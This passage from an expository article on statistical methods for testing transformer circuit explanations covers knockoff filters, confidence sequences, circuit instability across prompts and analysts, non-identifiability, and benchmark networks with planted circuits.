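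Collecting more text doesn't help if the assumed family of distributions is wrong. Romano and colleagues replace the Gaussian formula with a neural network that takes an activation vector and random noise and produces a knockoff vector. During training, they compare the joint distribution of originals and knockoffs before and after swaps, using the maximum mean discrepancy. This measure is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it detects differences beyond means and covariances. A second term in the training objective keeps each knockoff from resembling its original too closely, because exact copies would satisfy the swap property but give W = 0 for every activation.

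Barber and colleagues report that these deep knockoffs were extremely effective at controlling the FDR in experiments. The guarantee is still approximate, and the tester can't compute KLⱼ without knowing the true distribution. *ARK* (2023), a study of approximate knockoffs, also uses simulations to examine the FDR when the assumed distribution is estimated or wrong. A circuit tester could do the same by generating artificial outcomes from a few recorded activations and counting how many of the other activations the filter selects.

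### Nearly collinear activations

Even perfect knockoffs can have almost no power when A and B are highly correlated. As the correlation between A and B rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, A's correlation with its own knockoff rises from 0.8 to 0.98 to 0.998. When the outcome equals A and the score is the absolute correlation, W for A therefore falls from 0.2 to 0.02 to 0.002, which is too small to distinguish from zero in most datasets.

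One pair of highly correlated activations can weaken the test for all the others. The simplest construction, which Enkhbayar used, gives every activation the same sⱼ, which can be at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. That eigenvalue is close to zero if any combination of activations is nearly constant. Suppose activations A and B have a correlation of 0.99, and a third activation, C, is independent of both. The simplest construction gives C a knockoff whose correlation with C is 0.98, although an independent copy would have been valid. Candès and colleagues describe constructions that choose each sⱼ separately and would give C an independent copy, but these take more computation and cannot help A and B.

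When components are exactly collinear, important ones become null by definition. If X₃ = X₁ − X₂, each of the three is determined by the other two, so it adds no information and is null whatever the outcome depends on. This happens easily in a transformer because the residual stream is a sum. If a tester records a layer's residual stream and every output added to form it, they can calculate each of these vectors from the others. Two components that always carry the same signal, such as the two copies of X in the example of sufficient and necessary circuits, are also both null.

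Vu and colleagues group highly correlated neurons and use one representative for each group. This restores power, but a finding then applies to a group rather than a single neuron, so the tester has to ablate the members separately to find out which ones the network uses.

### Selecting with knockoffs and patching them in

In all these studies, the knockoffs go into a separate selection model, not into the network under study. A tester could also patch them into the network by replacing B with B̃ and rerunning the later layers. The swap property makes this attractive because A and B̃ have the same joint distribution as A and B. In the earlier example, where the output rises by 1 when A and B differ by more than 1.5, the extra term would still be active on only 0.08% of prompts, whether the tester replaces B alone or both activations.

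Knockoffs used for patching must be realistic in combination with all the other inputs to later layers, including activations the tester did not record. Like other conditional replacements, knockoffs also keep much of the original information (B̃ has a correlation of 0.8 with B), so a small patching effect is weak evidence that B is unimportant.

The FDR guarantee doesn't apply to patching. The selection model compares how well originals and knockoffs predict a fixed outcome, and the symmetry between null originals and their knockoffs makes the signs of null W values behave like fair coin flips. In a patching experiment, the network computes a new outcome from the knockoff. A component with no effect leaves the output unchanged, so there is no sign to count, while a component with an effect can change the output in either direction. A tester can use the selection model to shorten a list of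 candidates and then patch the remaining ones on fresh prompts, but the patching experiment needs its own null hypothesis and error rate.

Edges and paths raise further problems. All edges that leave a component carry the same output, so the filter cannot distinguish them by their recorded activations. If A affects the output only through B, A is null once B is among the recorded activations. In the IOI circuit, the filter could therefore fail to select heads that detect repetition if the later heads already contain their signal.

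The table shows which claims about circuits the guarantee supports, assuming that the knockoffs have the swap property.

| Claim | Does the guarantee support it? |
|---|---|
| The selected components carry information about the outcome that the other recorded components lack | Yes, with an average share of false findings of at most q |
| At most a share q of this particular list is false | No, because the limit applies to the average over repetitions |
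| The components left out are irrelevant | No, because they may be redundant or have weak effects |
| The network uses the selected components | No, because the filter never changes an activation in the network |
| A particular edge belongs to the circuit | No, because edges from the same component have identical activations |
| Information flows along a particular path | No, because later components can make earlier ones null |
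| The selected components form the causal mechanism | No, because the guarantee covers conditional association only |

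## How many runs, when to stop, and whether the circuit survives a new sample

The number of runs a circuit test needs depends on how precise the result has to be. If every score lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's bound gives a sufficient number without any further assumption about how the scores vary:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the half-width of the interval around the average score, and δ is the permitted chance that the interval misses the true average. A half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence needs 3.69/0.005, or 738 independent runs. A half-width of 0.01 needs 18,445.

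The bound is conservative because it allows for the most variable scores possible. If half the scores were 0 and half were 1, an ordinary interval based on the normal distribution would need 385 runs for the same half-width of 0.05. If the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the interval would need 16 runs, although the normal approximation is unreliable with so few runs.

### Prompts from the same template

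Hoeffding's bound also assumes that the runs are independent, and whether they are depends on how broad the claim is. Random prompts from Wang and colleagues' 15 IOI templates are independent draws if the claim covers only those templates. For a claim about the task in general, the templates are a small sample, and prompts that share a template will tend to have similar scores.

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. With m prompts per template, and a correlation of ρ between the scores of two prompts from the same template,

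effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

This is the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise average. The table shows it for 15 templates.

| Prompts in total | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 217 | 127 | 48 |
| 7,500 | 289 | 147 | 50 |
| Unlimited | 300 | 150 | 50 |

At ρ = 0.1, running ten times as many prompts adds the equivalent of only 20 independent ones. Writing new templates helps far more. With 150 templates and five prompts from each, the same 750 prompts are equivalent to 536 independent ones.

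Circuits can differ greatly between templates. Wu and colleagues found two almost separate groups of verb-agreement circuits in GPT-2 small. They also saw circuits depend on the template in the IOI and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M. In one case, they applied the circuit for a single sentence to a sentence from another template. On the second sentence, the full model correctly gave plural verbs 0.12 more probability than singular ones, while the circuit gave them 0.22 less.

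The safest approach is to treat each template's average as one observation. Hoeffding's half-width for 15 observations is 0.35, so a tester can conclude very little about a task in general from 15 templates without assuming something about how much templates differ.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Testers often check the score while an experiment is running and stop when it seems clear enough. Suppose a circuit's true recovery is 0.90, and a tester computes an ordinary 95% interval after each batch of prompts, stopping as soon as the interval excludes 0.90. With one look, the tester wrongly excludes the true value 5% of the time. This error rate rises to about 14% with five equally spaced looks, 19% with ten and 37% with 100. About half of these errors favour the circuit. The error rate rises because the running average fluctuates by chance, and each extra look gives the tester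 another opportunity to stop at an extreme value and report it as the final result. A tester who can keep adding prompts without limit is certain to get a favourable result eventually.

A confidence sequence prevents this. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average. The tester can check the results after every run and stop for any reason, because the guarantee covers every sample size at which they might stop.

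The simplest construction divides the 5% among the looks. The interval after n runs gets an error allowance of

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

and the tester puts δₙ in place of δ in Hoeffding's bound. The allowances for all n add up to δ, so the chance that any interval ever misses is at most 5%. But each interval is wider. After 738 runs the half-width is 0.11 instead of 0.05, and reaching 0.05 takes 4,172 runs.

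### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, uses confidence sequences and requires researchers to declare a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions in advance. It also uses a second kind of confidence sequence that needs far fewer runs when scores vary little.

The second kind works like a series of bets. To test whether the true average could be m, the tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and after each run multiplies it by

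1 + λ × (score − m)

The bet λ may depend on earlier runs but not on the current one, and Asiaee keeps it between −0.5 and 0.5. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, so the stake is an e-value and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The confidence interval contains every m whose stake is still below 20.

With m = 0.90 and λ = 0.5, a score of 0.97 multiplies the stake by 1.035, and a score of 0.60 multiplies it by 0.85. Consistently high scores therefore rule out 0.90 quickly, but even a perfect explanation multiplies the stake by only 1.05 per run, so it takes at least 62 runs. In Asiaee's experiments, the betting method took 64 runs when a network was compared with itself, because the bet starts at zero and has to grow, while the Hoeffding sequence took 889 runs.

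Asiaee also tested the guarantee by checking the interval after every 10 runs and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of 500 repetitions.

### Three heads or thirteen

For IOI, Asiaee ran GPT-2 small on a corrupted prompt and restored a circuit's heads to their activations on the normal prompt. The score for each run is

(patched − corrupted) / (normal − corrupted)

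where each term is a logit difference. Asiaee sets scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. The table gives the average and the number of runs that the betting sequence needed to certify two thresholds at 95% confidence.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Runs to certify 0.90 | Runs to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
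| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

With Hoeffding's bound, the 13-head circuit needed 1,875 runs to reach the 0.90 threshold, and the 3-head circuit did not reach it within 2,000. The betting method needs fewer runs, which makes repeated certification practical.

At the 0.90 threshold, the two circuits need nearly the same number of runs, 102 and 110, because both score well above it and pass almost as soon as the method allows. Passing at 0.90 is therefore little evidence about which heads belong in the circuit. The number of runs depends on the scores' distance from the threshold and their spread, and it doesn't measure how complete a circuit is. At 0.95 the two circuits' results differ more, but only because the 3-head circuit's average is closer to that threshold.

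The intervention also favours small circuits. The three heads are name movers, which come at the end of the computation, so restoring their normal activations brings back the result of all the earlier steps, including the detection of the repeated name, without rerunning them. A recovery of 0.964 therefore shows that the three heads' outputs carry nearly all of the answer, but not that the heads can compute it on their own. Testing that would require ablating everything else and letting the three heads compute their own activations.

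### What clipping hides

Clipping each score to the range from 0 to 1 makes the guarantees possible, but it changes the estimand. If a patch doubles the logit difference on every prompt, every raw score is 2 and every clipped score is 1, so the circuit looks perfect. If a patch recovers 100% on nine prompts and −400% on the tenth, the raw average is 50% and the clipped average is 90%. Either kind of failure could occur with a clipped average of 0.972, so a tester should report how many scores were clipped at each end.

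Asiaee considers clipping often acceptable because extreme scores can come from off-distribution activations instead of meaningful effects. Wu and colleagues give another reason to discount extreme scores, which is that the worst recovery ratios tended to occur on prompts where the full model's own effect was close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model was usually smaller on those prompts. In GPT-2 small, one verb-agreement prompt had an unfaithfulness (the distance of the recovery ratio from 1) of 0.267 with a 31-edge circuit and around 80 with a larger one. They had chosen both circuits for that prompt alone, so a poor match with other prompts could not explain the increase.

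They recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing, which gives little weight to prompts with tiny denominators. A tester can turn this into a claim about an average. As long as the normal logit difference exceeds the corrupted one on average, the circuit recovers at least 90% of the total effect exactly when the average of

(patched − corrupted) − 0.9 × (normal − corrupted)

is zero or more. This avoids clipping the ratios. Logit differences have no natural limits, though, so the tester must either justify a range for them or use a confidence sequence that makes other assumptions about extreme values.

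### How severe the intervention is

Asiaee's other experiments compress a classifier of handwritten digits by removing half of the 512 units in one layer, then check whether the compressed network behaves like the original. In each run, the tester takes each remaining unit and, with probability p, swaps its value for its value on another image, making the matching swap in the original network. Fidelity is the share of runs in which the two networks give the same answer.

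| How the layer was compressed | Fidelity at p = 0.1 | Fidelity at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merging units with a learned formula | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Removing random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

All three pass a threshold of 0.90 at p = 0.1, and all fall well short of it at p = 0.5. Even random removal passes the milder test, so a pass there is weak evidence that a compression method found the right units. The harsher test has a different drawback. At p = 0.5, about half of the layer's values come from one digit and half from another, a mixture that no single image is likely to produce. The result also depends more on how disagreement is measured. In a separate comparison at p = 0.5, counting different answers gave a fidelity of 0.674, while a clipped KL divergence gave 0.578. The two measures were indistinguishable at p = 0.2 or below. Reporting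 fidelity at several values of p is therefore more informative than certifying it at one.

### Looking for failures without biasing the score

A tester who finds a failure will want to try more interventions like it, but a plain average would then exaggerate how common failures are. Asiaee corrects for this with importance weights. A share 1 − α of the sampling still follows the declared distribution, and the remaining share α goes to suspected failures. Each score is then multiplied by

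weight = probability under the declared distribution / probability under the actual sampling

Suppose 10% of the declared interventions are of a risky type on which the explanation and the network disagree half the time, and they disagree on 2% of the rest. The true disagreement rate is 6.8%. If a share α = 0.3 of the runs is drawn only from the risky type and the rest from the declared distribution, 37% of the runs are risky and the unweighted disagreement rate is 19.8%. Weighting risky runs by 0.27 and the others by 1.43 brings the rate back to 6.8%. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), because a share 1 − α of the runs always follows the declared distribution.

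The correction removes the bias, but in Asiaee's tests a sampler that learned from past failures didn't reduce the median number of runs needed. Showing that a poor explanation had a fidelity below 0.70 took a median of 88 runs with ordinary random sampling and 118 with the learning sampler. Showing that a good explanation had a fidelity above 0.90 took 1,217 runs with random sampling and 3,800 with the learning sampler. Each median comes from only five repetitions, and the learning sampler needed fewer runs in three of the five on the first task. The learning sampler is probably most useful for collecting examples of failure for closer study.

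### The circuit is an estimate too

A confidence sequence applies to the score of one fixed circuit, so a tester who certifies many circuits and reports the best also needs a correction for multiple tests. But the circuit came from a search on a particular set of prompts, and a new set might have led to a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuit changes when the search uses new prompts.

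In one experiment, the exact effect of ablating an edge of GPT-2 small had a standard deviation across prompts that was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to approximate every edge's effect at once, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that a stable circuit is hard to identify from a limited sample. The exact effects alone don't support so strong a conclusion. If an effect's standard deviation across prompts is half its mean, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. The difficulty comes more from selecting edges, because a search has to separate thousands of them at a cut-off, and many may have nearly equal average effects.

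They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in either. For two circuits of 100 edges each, an index of 0.56 means about 72 shared edges, and 0.79 means about 88. They searched for circuits with EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages gradients over several steps between the corrupted and the normal input. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and the tasks were IOI, greater-than and verb agreement.

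| How the prompts changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resamples of one dataset | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New datasets for the same task | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The last row omits verb agreement, which had some of the highest errors, so the error in that row is not comparable with the errors in the other two rows.

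### Does the bootstrap overstate the instability?

A bootstrap resample draws n prompts with replacement from a dataset of n, so it repeats some prompts and contains only about 63% of the distinct ones. This could explain the low overlap of 0.56.

This explanation doesn't work for a search that ranks edges by their average effect. If an edge's effect has variance σ² across prompts, its average over n fresh prompts has variance σ²/n. The repeated prompts in bootstrap samples make their averages vary around the original dataset's average by almost exactly the same amount, which is why statisticians use the bootstrap to estimate standard errors.

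Bootstrapping can make a circuit look more stable than it is. Suppose every edge is useless and the search keeps the 1% with the highest average scores. Searches on two fresh datasets would share about 1% of their selected edges, while searches on two bootstrap resamples of one dataset would share about 13%, because an edge that scored high by chance in the original dataset tends to score high in both resamples.

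Bootstrap circuits should therefore overlap at least about as much as circuits from fresh datasets of the same size, but Méloux and colleagues found that they overlapped less. For IOI in the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, the average circuit error was 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets. This difference is too large to attribute to repeated prompts, so the two experiments probably differed in some other way. The datasets may have differed in size, but the paper does not report their sizes.

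The overlap also depends on the size of the circuits. With the same search method, another of their experiments found an IOI circuit of only seven edges in that Llama model, with an error of 0.65, so the bootstrap circuits were probably about as small. Two seven-edge circuits that share four edges have an overlap of 4/10, close to the observed average of 0.39. An error of 0.65 also means that the circuit disagrees with the model on about two prompts out of three, so it would fail a faithfulness test however stable it was. The verb-agreement circuit in GPT-2 small was apparently a single edge, and it had a perfect overlap of 1.00 in every resample.

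Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap resamples exceeds 0.8. The single-edge circuit would pass this test, so an overlap threshold is useful only if researchers also require a minimum faithfulness and report the circuit's size.

The figure of 0.79 is the better guide to results on a new sample, because fresh datasets contain real rather than simulated sampling noise. When new prompts are scarce, a tester can use smaller subsets without repeats, as Wu and colleagues did with four subsets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000. They found that part of the instability comes from EAP-IG itself, which multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient, even if the activation changed mostly where the gradient was small. Their alternative, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the activation changed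 at that step. Its circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were similarly faithful.

Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, whereas Wu and colleagues found that a model can use almost separate circuits for different templates. These results seem to conflict, probably because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts, while Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets before selecting edges. Averaging over a similar mixture of templates gives a similar circuit each time, even if the model doesn't use all of that circuit for any single template.

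### Different analysts, different circuits

Changing the settings of the search can alter a circuit more than changing the prompts. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues found two circuits for the greater-than task using searches that differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in which replacement activations they used. One circuit had 28 edges and the other had 10. They shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086, but their errors were nearly the same, at 0.19 and 0.20.

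The lowest overlaps partly reflect differences in size. In the base Llama model, two IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.016. One had 7 edges and the other 448, so this overlap (7/448) means that the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Reporting the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger would prevent readers from mistaking such a low overlap for almost complete disagreement.

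Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied analysts' choices on a much larger scale. The motive was regulatory. The EU's AI Act requires documentation of how high-risk systems work, and such documentation is worth little if two competent analysts would describe the same system differently. Mahale chose GPT-2 small and IOI, and varied seven choices:

- the search objective
- the ablation method
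- the source of the donor inputs
- the evaluation metric
- the size threshold
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed that selects the prompts

Every option came from published software, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main experiment. Of 15,840 combinations of these options, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends on early, middle or late layers and how widely the behaviour is spread. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, given for 41% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next, given for 28%, attributed it to late layers.

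The median overlap between circuits was 4%, again in large part because the circuits differed so much in size, from 10 to 10,000 edges. By Mahale's counts, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in 47% of all pairs, so those pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%. Mahale treats circuit size as the study's main confounder and also compares circuits of equal size. The statements still differ in 27% of those pairs, against 42% for random circuits, so an analyst's circuit is more consistent than chance.

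Fixing the evaluation metric for all analysts lowered the rate of disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%, more than fixing any other single choice. Fixing the seed lowered it only to 73.1%. The sample of prompts may still matter, because the other six choices were still free to cause disagreement. Comparing combinations that differ only in the seed would show how much it matters.

Not all of this variation is error. Two ablation methods can remove different information, and two metrics can measure different things, so the resulting circuits may each be correct for a different question. Stating the claim precisely rules out many of the alternative methods and metrics. The analyst can then vary the remaining choices, such as the search objective, to check whether a conclusion is robust.

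### Do the different circuits do the same thing?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* fixed the settings for each model and varied the prompts. The task was to copy the token that had followed the same five tokens earlier in the sequence. The study drew tokens from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixture, and repeated each search three times with new prompts. The average overlap between repeats in the same band fell from 0.80 in the smallest Pythia model tested (70 million parameters) to 0.39 in the largest (1.4 billion). In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three repeats.

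The circuits nevertheless worked interchangeably. Their accuracy on test prompts from another repeat was between 99.0% and 101.7% of their accuracy on prompts from their own repeat. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges found in only one band helped nearly as much on the other bands as on their own.

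Mahale objects that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. The circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* succeeded or failed together on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Many of these circuits barely did the task. A third of them had just 10 edges, and circuits of the smallest sizes chose the right name about half the time, so there was little behaviour for them to share. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for circuits with about 95% accuracy, which poor performance can't easily explain.

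The same objection applies to one piece of evidence in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were either both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts. These circuits had average accuracies of 88–96%. Two circuits with such accuracies and unrelated errors would agree on about 79–92% of prompts, so the observed agreement is roughly what chance would give. The shared edges are better evidence for a common mechanism, because they account for most of the circuits' performance in every condition.

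The two studies' results are compatible, although their titles suggest a conflict. One study kept the settings fixed and found that new prompts changed many edges but left a common core. In the other, the settings differed, so analysts were partly measuring different things, and the circuits varied enormously in size. Both studies cover only a few simple tasks.

A tester can repeat the search on several fresh datasets at a fixed size and keep the edges that most of the searches select. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The combined circuit then needs its own test on new prompts, with only the selected edges left intact. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, which is far more lenient because it restores connections that the search had removed. For the edges common to all five conditions, this lenient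 test raised accuracy from 12–62% to 51–99%, depending on the model.

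## What a passed test leaves open

Two quite different circuits can pass the same valid test on fresh prompts equally well. An equivalence test's error rate limits how often the tester accepts a circuit whose gap from the model exceeds the margin. If both circuits are within the margin, accepting both is not an error, even if they describe different mechanisms. Running more prompts doesn't help to choose between them, because it only confirms more precisely that both pass.

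*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates estimation error, which more data reduces, from non-identifiability. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. An explanation is non-identifiable if other, incompatible explanations fit the network equally well no matter how much data the tester collects.

### Two sufficient pathways

This happens in the earlier example, where components A and B each copy the input X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Under zero ablation, keeping A, B, or both reproduces the output perfectly. The hypothesis that A carries the answer and B is spare contradicts the hypothesis that their roles are reversed, but both pass this test.

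Preferring smaller circuits doesn't settle the choice between them either, since A alone and B alone are the same size. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that treats the two alike will score them equally.

Intervening on single components distinguishes the circuits. The tester fixes the value of A or B in the full network and compares the effect with each circuit's prediction. A circuit that omits a component predicts that fixing it will have no effect.

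| Intervention | Full network | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X (wrong if X = 0) | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 (wrong if X = 1) | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X (wrong if X = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 (wrong if X = 1) | X |

Only the circuit with both components is always right, and a preference for small circuits would have discarded it.

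The tie depends partly on zero ablation. Suppose X is 1 half the time and the tester replaces B's value with one from a random donor instead of zero. The circuit with A alone is then wrong whenever X is 0 and the donor's B is 1, which happens on a quarter of runs. But resampling doesn't remove the problem in general. If three components, A, B and C, copy X and the output is the value that at least two of them share, any two form a perfect circuit whatever replaces the third. Three conflicting circuits then pass under every kind of ablation. Here too, interventions on single components rule out these circuits. Flipping A in the full network changes nothing, because B and C still agree. In the circuit of A and B, the same flip makes the two disagree, so the output depends on C's replacement value and is wrong on some runs.

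### Counting the rivals

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed every way of assigning logic gates to the neurons that fitted the activations. The average circuit had 535.8 such interpretations, or about 45,500 in all.

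They also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could represent its variables. They scored each match by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The tester replaces a variable's value with the value it takes on another input, does the same to the matching neurons, and counts how often the algorithm and the network then give the same output. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match variables to neurons with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

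Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of competing explanations, but only up to four gates.

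The counts overstate the disagreement, because some of the competing interpretations hardly differ. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit. The first two differ only at the last neuron, which receives two signals, P and Q. In one it computes "not P", and in the other "Q and not P". These give different outputs only when P and Q are both 0, and none of the four possible inputs produces that combination. A tester could force it by taking P and Q from different runs, but the result would show how the network responds to a state it never reaches on its own.

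Other rival hypotheses differ more substantially. In the same network, either of two neurons could represent "at least one input is 1" with a perfect score, much as in the case of A and B.

It is unclear how far this extends to large models. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why it would.

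### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Passing an interchange intervention test is weak evidence if the tester has too much freedom in matching activations to variables. Causal abstraction requires a map that translates a network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, though the definition doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs give different activations in every layer, that every layer can produce every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps.

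Since a layer's activations identify the input, a sufficiently flexible map can compute what the algorithm would do and produce activations that give the right output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. They prove that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited sample.

Their experiments show that it is often learnable, even for networks that can't do the task, a case the theorem doesn't cover. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on IOI. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order both times ("A and B … A gave to") or in reverse. With a flexible non-linear map, IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. A tester who saw only this score would conclude that random weights implement an algorithm for IOI.

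In the largest model, the score for linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training and approached 100% only at the end. But it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may itself learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues find the linear result intuitively more convincing but say they can't justify this intuition formally.

The flexible map did well on new sentences with familiar names, so these did not expose the problem. Its IIA was low only when the training and test sets had no names in common. Anyone who fits a map should therefore hold out whole names as well as whole templates, and should also fit the same kind of map to a randomised network.

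### The realist and pragmatic replies

A realist can answer that the network does run one particular computation, and that a weak test's failure to identify it is not evidence against this. The example of A and B supports this reply, because a richer set of interventions left only one candidate. If a candidate exactly predicts the result of every intervention, adding interventions can only rule out other candidates.

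Palumbo and colleagues extend the test by checking the whole chain up to each internal step as well as the step itself, because small errors can accumulate. Ten steps that each fail on 2% of inputs could together fail on as many as 20%. Palumbo and colleagues consider their conditions necessary for a valid explanation but perhaps not sufficient.

Nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidate explanations in a large network, which is a problem for the realist. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and the backup heads show that one head's effect can depend on several others. In the XOR network, all 159 placements perfectly predicted the effects of swapping single variables, so those swaps could not separate them. More elaborate interventions are also more likely to create off-distribution activations. *The Dead Salmons of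 AI Interpretability* treats identifiability as a requirement for realist claims. When several explanations fit the evidence, it recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

A pragmatist doesn't need a unique explanation, only one that serves its purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. In the example, a researcher can use either A or B to predict the output, but not to switch the behaviour off, because deleting A leaves the output unchanged. The purpose determines which interventions an explanation has to predict, and so which rival explanations matter. Pragmatism seems the more workable position for circuits, if researchers state the purpose before the test. They still need a reference distribution, because a useless explanation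 can look useful by chance.

### Networks with known circuits

On either view, a tester needs to know how often a test accepts a wrong circuit, and can measure this on networks whose circuits are known in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes the compiler that Shi and colleagues used for two of their six circuits. The programmer writes in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The compiler turns each calculation at a single position into an MLP and each calculation that combines positions into an attention head. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, then arranges the parts in layers.

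In the program that computes the share of tokens that are the letter x, one MLP marks each x and the attention head after it averages the marks. The architecture alternates attention and MLP layers, so the compiled model also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end that do nothing. Flagging either as important is a false discovery. But this is an easy challenge, because components that contribute nothing are unlikely to mislead any test. Lindner and colleagues note that compiled models can be sparse and inefficient and are not necessarily realistic.

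Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made the problem harder by training 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. They took 85 of the circuits from Tracr programs and the other from a simplified account of IOI. The training penalises a network in three ways:

- if it gives a wrong answer;
- if swapping the activation of a component in the circuit doesn't change the output as the same swap in the program would;
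- if swapping the activation of any other component changes the output.

They added the last penalty to an existing method. Without it, components outside the intended circuit often affected the output. In their example, the trained weights are distributed much like those of an ordinary transformer, while most weights in the compiled version are zero.

To estimate a test's false-positive rate, the tester applies it to components outside the planted circuit and counts how often the result is "important". To estimate its power, the tester counts how many of the planted circuit's components it detects. In a sufficiency test, a false positive occurs when a circuit passes even though the tester has deliberately damaged it beyond the margin.

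Such estimates are imprecise if they rest on few networks. If a test makes one decision per network and errs on 4 of the 86, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from 1.3% to 11.5%, which is too wide to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one. Testing many components per network adds less information than the same number of independent tests would, because the components share weights and prompts. Training more networks is feasible, though, since Gupta and colleagues usually trained each network in one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

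The known answer also depends on the type of ablation. Under mean ablation, only components in the planted circuits had an effect. Under zero ablation, some components outside the circuits also had an effect, because the training lets them contribute a constant that zero ablation removes. A tester who uses zero ablation could therefore count correct detections of these effects as false positives.

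Gupta and colleagues used the networks to compare search methods, scoring each by the area under its ROC curve. This is the probability that the method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it. ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), a method that uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep, but was not distinguishable from EAP-IG. An earlier comparison on hand-built circuits had not found a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. A good ranking doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate at any particular threshold, so a tester still has to measure that rate directly.

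### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, from October 2026, tests the faithfulness score itself on ten InterpBench networks and four tasks with hand-built circuits: IOI, greater-than, docstring and acronym completion. The researchers ran four search methods 30 times each on every task and cut each result to the size of the known circuit.

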